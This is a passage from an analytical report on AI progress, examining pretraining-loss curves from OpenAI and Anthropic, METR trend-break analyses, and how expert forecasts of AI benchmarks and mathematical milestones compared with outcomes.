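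Some direct evidence about judgement comes from METR's November 2026 tests. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers to use, and the staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had found earlier that AI agents do substantially worse when a person judges their work as a whole than when an automatic check scores it.

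These results show that models are behind in such work, but not how fast the models are improving at it. METR says that time horizons in other domains follow similar exponential trends from different starting points, which suggests some spillover but doesn't show that those trends got steeper in 2024. The survey of office tasks by Mertens and colleagues compares the best models only from the spring of 2024 onwards, so it has no earlier rate of improvement for comparison. To find a break in these fields, researchers would need human ratings of work by models from 2022 or 2023 as well as by today's models.

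### A small jump and a steeper line

For the fields that researchers have measured well, the arrival of reasoning models was a modest level jump followed by a lasting change of slope. The jump was worth between nine months and two years of progress on the ECI and was hardly visible at first on the time horizon. With the slopes from the September 2026 fit, the lead over the old ECI trend after $t$ years is

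$$\frac{4.7 + 7.8\,t}{6.4}\ \text{years},$$

which comes to 0.7 years at the start, 1.9 after one year and 3.2 after two. The original jump makes up less than a quarter of the lead by then. Claude Fable 5.2's score in November 2026 was more than four years ahead of the old line. The time horizon gives a smaller lead. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that two years of doubling every three and a half months, instead of every seven, put models about two years ahead.

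No single release produced the steeper trend, so AI Impacts' method would find no ten-year discontinuity in the series. The change would also have been hard to recognise early, because it takes several models to establish a slope, whereas a jump is visible on the day of the release. METR mentioned a possible speed-up in March 2025, based on about six data points, but METR and Epoch AI did not have enough models to measure it with any confidence until 2026. By then, public models had been on the steeper trend for more than a year.

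## The 2026 break in pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss. This is a model's error at predicting unseen text, measured in the stage before reasoning training. By this measure, OpenAI's progress became about seven times faster in early 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which includes OpenAI's models, has no matching break.

### What the number measures

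Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". To score the last word, show the model the first three and note how likely it thought "chocolate" was to follow. Do this for every token in the test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i .$$

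If a model gives "really" a probability of 50%, "like" 80% and "chocolate" 25%, the loss $L$ is (0.69 + 0.22 + 1.39)/3 = 0.77. Perplexity is $e^L$, here about 2.15, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 2.15 tokens. Log-perplexity is therefore another name for the loss.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that predicting text is equivalent to compressing it, and that most AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a very good compressor. Pretraining loss has no passing threshold, so even a small improvement in prediction lowers it. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and unlike a benchmark, it doesn't run out of hard questions. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that it has held up well while many benchmarks have become obsolete.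 The loss has a floor, because no program can know what name a programmer will pick for a variable, but today's models have not visibly reached it.

A loss value doesn't show which abilities come with it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a comment on the data by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

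### OpenAI's thirteen models

Pachocki gave losses for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same text, which OpenAI took from its own codebase and kept out of training. The table combines some of these losses with scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI. The figures come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

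| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.732 | – |

Two days after OpenAI's post, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fits two straight lines to the losses by release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out the internal model. Techkoll, a Swedish technology site, reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times.

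Standard scaling laws predict the opposite. Under these laws, multiplying compute by a fixed factor lowers the loss by a fixed percentage, so if compute grows steadily, the loss should fall a little less each year.

The break looks large when measured in years of progress. At the new rate, the loss fell by 0.117 between February and November 2026, a drop that would have taken 5.3 years at the old rate. After those nine months, OpenAI was therefore 4.6 years ahead of its old trend.

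That figure relies on an old trend that was far from linear. GPT-4's loss was 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's, about as much as the slow trend line falls over its whole span. A long plateau followed, and Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. The rate of 0.022 a year is therefore an average of a steep drop and a flat stretch. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and GPT-4 from March 2023, so the first drop took at most 15 months, a rate of at least 0.064 a year. At that rate, the fall in 2026 equaled less than two years of progress.

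The points on the plateau also aren't independent. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly identical losses, as one would expect if OpenAI built all three on much the same pretrained base. A chart by release date makes them look like three separate pieces of evidence that pretraining had stalled.

### Doubts about the ruler

Some critics suspect that the shape of the curve comes partly from how OpenAI measured loss. One concern is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a model's loss averages 0.91 per token on a text of 1,000 tokens, for a total of 910. If a new tokenizer cuts the same text into 950 longer tokens and the model predicts the text equally well, the loss per token rises to 0.96. Mowshowitz reports a worry that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. Such an error would hide progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make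 the plateau look flatter, but it couldn't produce a sharp fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

The training data are a more serious problem. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the best public recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models by benchmark scores rather than by loss on a fixed text, because a model trained on more text like the test text will have a lower loss on it without being more able in general. They found that better data had cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better model recipes had cut it 3.7-fold.

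OpenAI's test text is code, and the philosopher Toby Ord objected that recent models train with more emphasis on code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tested how much this matters by measuring the losses of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models on code, web text and a miscellaneous mix. After adjusting for tokenizers, Ivanov found that the choice of text made little difference to how well loss predicted ECI scores.

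That answers the objection for comparisons across many companies' models. But OpenAI in particular could still have put much more code into its training mix in early 2026, which would have abruptly lowered its loss on code. Raschka thinks some future gains in pretraining will come from such adjustments. OpenAI also acknowledges that its held-out text is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact, and a fall from 0.90 to 0.76 is a lot to attribute to the measurement, but a switch towards code could account for some of it.

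### Two years of research at once

LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, accepts the break as real and gives it an ordinary cause. The post starts from the widely held view that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. A model code-named Spud followed around March 2026, close to METR's February break, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman described it as two years of research arriving together. On this account, the company fixed its training problems, applied two years of human research it had been unable to use, and then ran several larger training runs on computing capacity it already had, an overhang like the one in Go before AlphaGo.

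The dates fit this story. gw puts five to six months between Spud and the GPT-6.2 base model, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so there was time for overlapping runs. gw calls the story the null hypothesis to beat, without claiming it is certainly true, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

GPT-4.5 gives the account some support. It was larger than models released around the same time, and its loss was about the same as that of GPT-5.5, a much later release. So OpenAI could already reach a lower loss in early 2025 by training a larger model, and the plateau in its other models doesn't show that pretraining had reached a limit.

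If gw is right, the slope of 0.156 a year is a catch-up rate and will end when the stored research runs out. The main rival explanation is that AI systems now do much of the work of AI research, in which case the steep slope could last or get steeper. Both explanations predict a sudden fall in 2026, so a single company's curve can't show which is right. A second company that had not stalled would be a better test, because gw's account predicts no sharp break there.

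### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan (2026) supplied that second curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, measured loss on the company's own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. 机器之心 lists a loss of 0.313 for Claude 1, 0.279 for three successive Sonnet models from June 2024 to February 2025, and 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2. These figures show a milder change in 2026 than the plunge 机器之心 describes.

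| Interval | Loss | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 (March 2023) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 0.313 to 0.279 | 0.018 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 0.279 to 0.250 | 0.025 |
| Mythos Preview to Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | 0.250 to 0.243 | 0.017 |
| Internal model of August 2026 to that of November 2026 | 0.238 to 0.225 | 0.052 |

The first three rows show no clear change of pace. The loss fell faster after that, and the two steps in the last row came within three months. From Mythos Preview to the November internal model, the loss fell by 0.043 a year, about twice the earlier rate. But this compares an internal model with ones the company had already introduced, and internal models reach a given loss earlier. The August internal model had almost the same loss as Fable 5.2, which came out later. The speed-up would be smaller without the internal models.

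METR reached a similar view after adding Anthropic's data to its analysis. According to Techkoll, METR judged that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, and that this may be partly because OpenAI's loss was flat beforehand while Anthropic's kept falling.

This favours gw's explanation for most of the sevenfold break, because the company that had stalled shows a sharp bend, while the other, which had not stalled, shows a mild one at most. AI may still have given some help at both companies, and if that help were just beginning to matter, a mild speed-up is about what one would expect to see first.

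Anthropic's ability scores do have a break, but at a different time. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread still active in late 2026, separates the ECI record by company. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025, so each company sped up once, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice. nostalgebraist asks why many people attribute Anthropic's change to AI coding assistants when the cause could be large-scale reinforcement learning, which arrived there a year later than at OpenAI. The loss curve is consistent with that explanation, since reinforcement learning raises scores without lowering pretraining loss.

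### Why the scores did not bend

Loss and ability scores have each improved without a matching change in the other. From GPT-4o to o3, OpenAI's loss hardly moved while its score rose by 22 points. In 2026 the loss fell steeply while the scores stayed on trend. METR's researchers had some reason to expect a break in the scores, because loss probably reflects at least some aspects of intelligence. According to Techkoll, they found none in the ECI or in the METR Capability Index (MCI). Kinniment and colleagues describe how the MCI is constructed in an appendix to their November report.

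The difference in scales can't fully explain why loss bent in February and the ECI did not. Smoothly rescaling an axis doesn't remove a sharp sevenfold bend, so if the two were scales for the same underlying ability, both would have bent. At least one of them must measure something the other doesn't.

By a rough calculation, the ECI has risen much less than the fall in pretraining loss would predict. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 and the ECI rose by 10 points, or about 360 points per unit of loss. At that ratio, METR's new slope alone would add 56 points a year, three to four times the ECI's recent pace. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by 0.141, which should have raised the ECI by 50 points, but it rose by 27. Either a given fall in loss now improves ability less, or some other source of progress weakened as pretraining improved.

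In a note of 5 December, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed a version of the second possibility. They suggest that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, the text a model writes while working on a problem. The ECI and MCI both let models use output tokens flexibly, so a score depends on both the quality of the base model and how much the model gains from writing more. If OpenAI's progress in 2024 and 2025 came mostly from making better use of long answers, and its progress in 2026 mostly from better base models, the loss would stay flat and then fall sharply, while the scores could rise steadily throughout.

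The idea explains the earlier disagreement very well, because o1 and o3 are models that learned to use long answers. It explains 2026 less well, because it requires one source of progress to have slowed down at about the time the other sped up. That could be a coincidence, or OpenAI may have moved staff and compute from the first to the second. METR presents the idea only as a possible explanation, in a type of note that gets less review than its reports.

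By Ivanov's measurements, about half of the progress among open models (95% interval, 35% to 75%) didn't show up in the loss. The ECI rose by 6.9 points a year for base models of the same loss, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. Ivanov isn't sure that this carries over to the leading companies' models. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan treats a model's loss as a guide to the least it can do and doesn't take it to imply an upper limit. GPT-4.5, for example, predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

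Whether OpenAI had a trend break in 2026 depends on which of two sensible measures we use. Pretraining loss shows a break that the ECI doesn't, but it doesn't show the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, which the ECI does.

### Measurements that would decide it

Raschka asked for a version of OpenAI's chart that plots loss against training compute instead of date. On that chart, the 2026 models should lie close to the old curve if the loss fell because OpenAI ran much larger training runs, and well below it if the loss fell because of new methods. OpenAI's curve comes without compute figures, but Anthropic has disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 models with less than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, far less than outsiders had assumed, and Kaplan credits algorithms for most of the recent growth in ability.

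Evaluators could test METR's idea by scoring models from 2024 to 2026 under the same set of output-token limits, starting with a very small one. If the idea is right, scores under the smallest limit should show a break in early 2026 and scores under the largest should not. It would also help to measure the loss of every company's models on the same new text, including prose and code, and to count it per character so that tokenizers don't matter. Scores for OpenAI's November model would show whether the ability measures are merely late, but Anthropic had none for its comparison.

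The next few models will be informative too, as long as companies keep reporting honestly. Pachocki proposed using the loss to set common limits on how fast companies advance. Kaplan objects that a limit would give companies a reason to make their losses look worse, which they could easily do by changing how a training run ends. Deliberate delays will also affect the curves. In late November Anthropic postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

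Pachocki saw groundbreaking mathematics begin at a loss of about 0.76 and expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's internal model was at 0.732 in November 2026. The company would reach 0.70 in two and a half months at the pace METR measured since February, or in a year and a half at the pace of the years before.

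## Expert surprise and breaks in trend

Outsiders couldn't watch OpenAI's pretraining loss fall in 2026, so they learned of the progress from what the models did. Many well-informed people said they hadn't expected it, especially in mathematics. Their surprise doesn't show that ability jumped, because people can be surprised by steady progress they weren't following. A real jump can also be expected by engineers who have read the plans.

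Expert surprise means that an outcome occurred after informed people gave it a low probability. If they gave it probability $p$, the surprise is $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so an event they put at 50% carries 1 bit and an event they put at 8% carries 3.6. When they forecast a quantity, such as a test score, we can instead measure how far into the tail of the forecast the result fell. Both measures require a written forecast. Remarks to journalists are a poor substitute, as the guesses about Go showed.

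We can look for a break in trend without asking forecasters, but whether we find one depends on the scale and starting date we choose. Findings of surprise depend on whom we ask and when.

### Four combinations

| | Break in the series | No break in the series |
|---|---|---|
| **Surprise** | Famous open problems in mathematics, 2026 | Coding agents, late 2025 |
| **Little surprise** | Intercontinental missile, 1957 | RE-Bench scores, 2025 |

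Coding agents are the clearest case of experts being surprised without a break in the trend. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a well-known programmer, called AI agents "slop" and thought it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later he compared them to a powerful alien tool. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, attributes the change of mood mainly to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in between. Yet the Epoch Capabilities Index was rising no faster than it had since the first reasoning models. Wiblin argues that the chance of a mistake at each step had gradually fallen until it became quicker to hand a well-specified job to the model than to do it oneself.

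The speed of the intercontinental missile, by contrast, was centuries ahead of trend, but engineers expected it because they could calculate it in advance. Both superpowers were building such missiles by the mid-1950s, though the Soviet launch still shocked the public.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports forecasts for an ordinary year. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, predicted where several benchmarks would stand at the end of the year. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, the best score at the time was about 0.6. The median forecast was 1.1, and the result was 1.13. General progress had sped up a few months before the survey, and the forecasters seem to have allowed for that.

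The two best-known failures of AI forecasting, on the MATH benchmark and the International Mathematical Olympiad, are missing from the table because neither had much of a data series in which a break could appear.

### The MATH contest

MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems with written rather than multiple-choice answers. In August 2021 the best AI system got 6.9% of them right. That month Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's research group opened a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best AI score on MATH and three other benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. Each question had $5,000 in prizes.

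| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| CIFAR-10 with adversarial images | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in* that the results on MATH and MMLU both fell in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. The forecasters had expected accuracy on MATH to pass 50% in 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that was aggressive. When MATH was released, at least one person called it pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

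The contest's software limited how wide a range the forecasters could enter, which partly excuses their error. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting team, about $2,500 for a separate forecast with no such limit, and the team gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would be above 50.3% by 2026.

The 50.3% came from Minerva, a model Google announced on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts fell due. Steinhardt puts the previous record at about 7%. The forecast of 12.7% was therefore far too low, but it would have been too high if the deadline had been a day earlier. Forecasting a record partly means forecasting publication dates, and with only one or two announcements a year, a forecast can be badly wrong even if the forecaster understands the technology.

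The forecasters had very little data on MATH itself from which to see a trend. A commenter on Steinhardt's post recalled that the only results available were from GPT-2 and GPT-3, which scored below 15% on nearly every topic. That history is too short for AI Impacts' method.

The same commenter pointed out that scores on LAMBADA, a test of predicting missing words, had risen from 7.3% in the paper that introduced it to 49% within a year. A forecaster could have collected many such cases to estimate how fast scores usually rise once people start working on a new benchmark. The GPT-3 results also came from a model that wasn't writing out its steps, so there were simple improvements that nobody had yet tried on this test. Both facts were reasons to make a wide forecast. The commenter thought, admittedly with hindsight, that even a score of 80% deserved more than a one-in-twenty chance.

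Forecasts improved a great deal once Minerva had provided a real data point. In July 2022 Steinhardt published a forecast for June 2023, made by listing possible sources of improvement, such as larger models and more mathematical training text, and estimating how much each would add. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt 2023) reports that the actual result was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of that forecast. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did about as well.

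Some forecasters missed even the new data point. In mid-2022 the Forecasting Research Institute was running a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on general questions. The superforecasters' first forecasts for MATH in 2024 had a 95th percentile of 55%, when the record was already 50.3% or about to be. Steinhardt thinks they hadn't noticed Minerva. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament. If 2024's scores had surprised someone relying on the first forecasts, the surprise would have had nothing to do with a break in trend.

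### A gold medal at 8%

In late 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, long-standing opponents in the debate about AlphaGo, looked for a short-term question on which they disagreed. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest of six problems for school students. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) gives their forecasts. Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold in any contest from 2022 to 2025 at less than 8%, and the chance of one solving the hardest problem at less than 4%. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16% or more, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

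Other forecasters were at least as doubtful that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament gave this a 2.3% probability of happening by 2025, and subject experts gave it 8.6%. In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved the same five problems, just enough for gold.

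| Forecaster | Probability of gold | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 2.6 bits |
| Subject experts | 8.6% | 3.5 bits |
| Christiano | 8% | 3.6 bits |
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 5.4 bits |

By this scoring Yudkowsky beat Christiano by one bit, the amount Christiano had offered beforehand. One bit is the evidence that one coin flip landing heads gives to someone who says the coin has two heads over someone who says it is fair. Yudkowsky was also surprised, since he had given it only a 16% chance. He based that number on a general sense that such things are hard to rule out, and had studied the contest little.

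The medal itself was a fairly small step. Google's specialised system AlphaProof had already solved four of the six problems in 2024. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, on which 30 is medium-hard and 50 is "brutal". The five problems that the models solved in 2025 were rated 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25. The sixth was rated 50, and neither model solved it. Only one other contest since 2000 had so many problems rated 25 or lower. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 the year before, so the hardest problem that AI solved was easier in 2025 than in 2024, even though the medal improved from silver to gold.

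Reliability improved. The 2025 models had one attempt at each problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap, which is hard when no computer can check the argument. But in May 2025 Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from the US national contest, so Epoch AI saw no advance in the difficulty of the problems that models could solve.

Christiano had anticipated this kind of luck. He raised his estimate for gold because an AI would have four tries, and the problems might happen to suit a machine in one of those years. He was much more confident that AI would not solve the hardest problems, and in 2025 it did not solve the hardest one.

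He also wrote down in advance what he would conclude if he lost. He would treat the loss as little evidence about extrapolating trends, "since we have ~no trend to extrapolate", or about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, since few people had invested in automated theorem proving. But he expected to raise his probability of a hard takeoff, meaning a very abrupt one, from 30% to 50%, because a gold medal would suggest that engineering effort limits progress more than the slow scaling of AI systems does. The way the medal was won weakens that reason. The winners were general language models of the kind companies had been scaling up all along, and Epoch AI cites outside tests in which an ordinary public model got much of the way to gold when given more computing time per problem.

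### Famous problems in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that underlies much of what mathematicians believe about prime numbers (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

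The evening before that announcement, a dinner companion asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson whether AI would still need several more years to prove the hypothesis. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls advising his companion not to be sure, because AI had already got partway. The hypothesis says that certain zeros of a function all lie exactly on one line. For more than a century, mathematicians could show only that every such zero is less than 1/2 away from that line, and AI had cut that limit to 3/8. So the seemingly sudden proof had an intermediate step, visible to the few people who followed the subject.

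Was there a break in any series, though? Before 2026, mathematicians had solved one of the Clay problems in about 25 years, the Poincaré conjecture. If solutions arrived independently at that average rate, the chance of two or more in a single year would be

$$1-e^{-0.04}(1+0.04) \approx 0.0008,$$

or about 1 in 1,300. If the true rate had been five times higher and mathematicians had merely been unlucky, it would still be about 2%. Somebody choosing this list after the event will naturally pick one where AI did well, which weakens the test, but a factor of that size is hard to explain by choice alone. The rate at which famous problems fall has changed.

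That does not mean that mathematical ability jumped by a similar amount. The remaining problems on a list like Clay's are the ones the best people in the world failed to solve, so an AI can improve for years, from a weak student to a good professional, without solving one. Once it passes those people, it may solve several within months. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) gives the steps in between: in 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, in 2024 they could barely solve school competition problems, in 2025 they won Olympiad gold, and in early 2026 they were solving some of the lesser open problems left by Paul Erdős. Each step was a large gain on the one before, though the last was the one that made the news.

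### Discoveries, counted

In August 2026, before either proof, two METR researchers looked for changes in slope in every public record of discoveries they could find. They took January 2026 as the most likely date for AI's effect to appear. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports different results for three fields.

Developers began disclosing security flaws much faster. The table gives the number they disclosed, with the 2026 pace scaled up to a full year.

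| Software | All of 2025 | 2026, up to | Yearly pace against 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 8 times |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 2.5 times |

AI systems or AI security firms account for much of the rise in the first two rows but only a small share of the credits in the others. People were also spending far more money on looking for flaws. In one database METR cites, the number of flaws that attackers had exploited grew by 10% in the first half of 2026, while the total number of flaws grew by 45%. The break in trend is therefore in the discovery of flaws, with a smaller break, if any, in harm.

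METR thought that progress in mathematics had probably accelerated, but this was hard to prove. New papers in combinatorics rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but more papers need not mean more discoveries. On a list of 100 open problems kept by the mathematician Ben Green, people had solved just under two a year from 2019 to 2025. In the first seven and a half months of 2026, two problems and half of another were solved. Even if the half is counted as a whole, the old rate would produce three or more solutions in that time by chance about one time in nine. The evidence in August therefore did not establish a break in trend, but the Clay list did by late November.

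METR followed seven measures of algorithmic progress, including the time needed to train a small language model, the strength of the chess program Stockfish on fixed hardware and the speed of a commercial optimisation program. AI had contributed some records, but none of the trends had clearly changed. Stockfish, for example, went on gaining about 50 Elo points a year. METR's researchers called this a puzzle, because language models had been setting records on individual optimisation problems since January. The experts had expected a break in trend that did not appear, and people who argue that AI keeps surprising the experts seldom mention surprises of this kind.

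METR suggests that the fields may differ because some get more spending, some have tasks that suit the models better, companies keep their findings secret, or the data are poor. AI agents collected and analyzed the data, and the researchers warn that mistakes probably remain.

### Patel's change of mind

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a widely followed podcast, changed his views a great deal within a year. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) doubted that companies were close to AI that learns as people do, since they were still training skills into models one at a time on tasks with checkable outcomes. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November 2026 he thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, perhaps within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.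 AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

He also argues that the abilities of current models should matter more in AI research than in mathematics. The models, he says, are good at well-defined problems where persistence and wide reading help and a computer can check the answer. Mathematicians value new concepts more than long lists of settled conjectures, but an AI company would be delighted with a long list of small, tested improvements.

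METR's algorithm series are the closest public test of that step, and as of August they did not support it. Training a small model faster is a well-defined problem with a quick, automatic check, and people had applied a great deal of AI to it with modest gains. But companies have reason to keep their best training methods private, and Patel can cite a later METR finding, from inside Anthropic, that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. His case depends mainly on this evidence about AI research. His surprise about mathematics adds little to it, except as a reason to distrust what he believed in December.

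### How smooth progress surprises people

The cases above have three main causes. One is that nobody was tracking a trend, as with MATH and the Olympiad. Without a trend, people judge by how hard the task seems, but a task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for machines.

A threshold can also hide steady gains until they produce a success, just as pass marks make benchmark scores jump. Winning a medal, proving a famous theorem and saving a programmer time are all thresholds of this kind. An agent that fails only slightly less often than last month's draws little attention.

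Forecasters can also be surprised because they don't believe the trend they have. In the 2025 survey, the median forecast for Cybench, a set of professional computer-security exercises, was 62%, and the result was 82%. Epoch AI read the respondents' reasons and found that many had argued from how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the trend. Others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores. The same group expected the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. Extending the trend would not have been enough for revenue, which grew nearly fivefold when many respondents had extrapolated two- or threefold growth.

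The 2022 tournament is a broader test of whether to distrust trends. Its individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend, or one that assumed no change. Even the median of all their forecasts didn't beat the trend. Part of the reason is that many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which simple rules predict well. Extrapolation can also overestimate progress. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, forecasters in the 2025 survey expected 88%, but the actual score was 80.9%. They overshot partly because some assumed that scores always rise quickly through the steep part of an S-curve.

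### How far to update

Let $B$ be a break in some series and $S$ a surprised expert. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(B\mid S)}{P(\text{no }B\mid S)}=\frac{P(B)}{P(\text{no }B)}\times\frac{P(S\mid B)}{P(S\mid \text{no }B)}.$$

Suppose one series in ten breaks over the period in question, and a break surprises the experts 90% of the time. If the experts are well calibrated, and a smooth series surprises them only 5% of the time, surprise is 18 times as likely with a break as without one, and it raises the chance of a break from 10% to 67%. But AI forecasters have been surprised much more often than 5% of the time. Two of the four results in Steinhardt's first year fell far into the tails of the forecasts, and one of the five benchmark forecasts in the 2025 survey was badly off. If a smooth series surprises them a third of the time, surprise is only 2.7 times as likely with a break as without one,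 and it raises the chance of a break to only 23%.

So an expert's surprise is weaker evidence of a break the more often that expert is wrong. The inputs are rough, and three misses in nine is too small a sample to rely on, particularly as some of those misses may have been real breaks. But the size of the effect seems about right, since Christiano's planned move from 30% to 50% on hard takeoff implies a factor of 2.3 in the odds.

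Expert surprise is modest evidence of a break in trend, and it should mostly stop mattering once somebody has measured the series. A programmer who was stunned by agents in December 2025 could have looked at the capability index and seen the earlier trend continuing. In computer security, the count of new flaws shows a break whether or not anyone was surprised. Surprise is useful mainly where there are no measurements, as with the Olympiad in 2021, and even there it can't distinguish a jump from the continuation of a trend nobody had plotted.

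The loss of trust should be larger, but not on every subject. On the four AI questions that the 2022 tournament has resolved, the superforecasters gave the outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and the subject experts 24.6%. If the four questions were independent, the outcomes would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1, or six bits. But the same rapid progress in language models drove all four, so the fair weight is probably nearer one and a half bits, the average per question. Over all 38 resolved questions, including those on climate and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both groups were also too optimistic about climate technology, so they do not underestimate every technology.

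Forecasts of AI benchmark results have mostly been too late, and a forecaster can correct for that by moving expected dates earlier and widening the range, without assuming any jump. Even with that correction, forecasts can differ widely. After the events of 2026, the AI researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of an explosion in AI ability before 2029 at about 20%, while the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50% (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Christiano, who doubted the gold medal, now gives one chance in three that superintelligence could arrive within a year if nobody slows down (Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

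Experts deserve much more trust when they predict the next score in a series that already has several points than when they say confidently that something AI has never done won't happen before, say, 2030. Their predictions for MATH in 2023 and for most benchmarks in 2025 were of the first kind.

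## The argument from past jumps to a sudden rise in general AI

Expert surprise is weak evidence, so anyone who expects a sudden arrival of general AI has to argue from the record of past jumps. That argument needs four claims:

1. Past changes of method in AI produced real discontinuities.
2. AI will need another change of method before it becomes general.
3. A jump on one task carries over to general ability.
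4. The next change of method will resemble the past ones.

Hardly anyone defends the list in exactly this form. Eliezer Yudkowsky comes closest, and Paul Christiano has disputed his view for years. They debated it in writing in September 2021, beginning with Yudkowsky's running commentary on Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021).

### How big were the past jumps?

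The best-known crossovers fall short of AI Impacts' ten-year standard. AlexNet was three to six years ahead of its trend, and the first AlphaGo was about five years ahead. AlphaFold 2 was about two years ahead on the hardest proteins, though its lead is larger on other scales.

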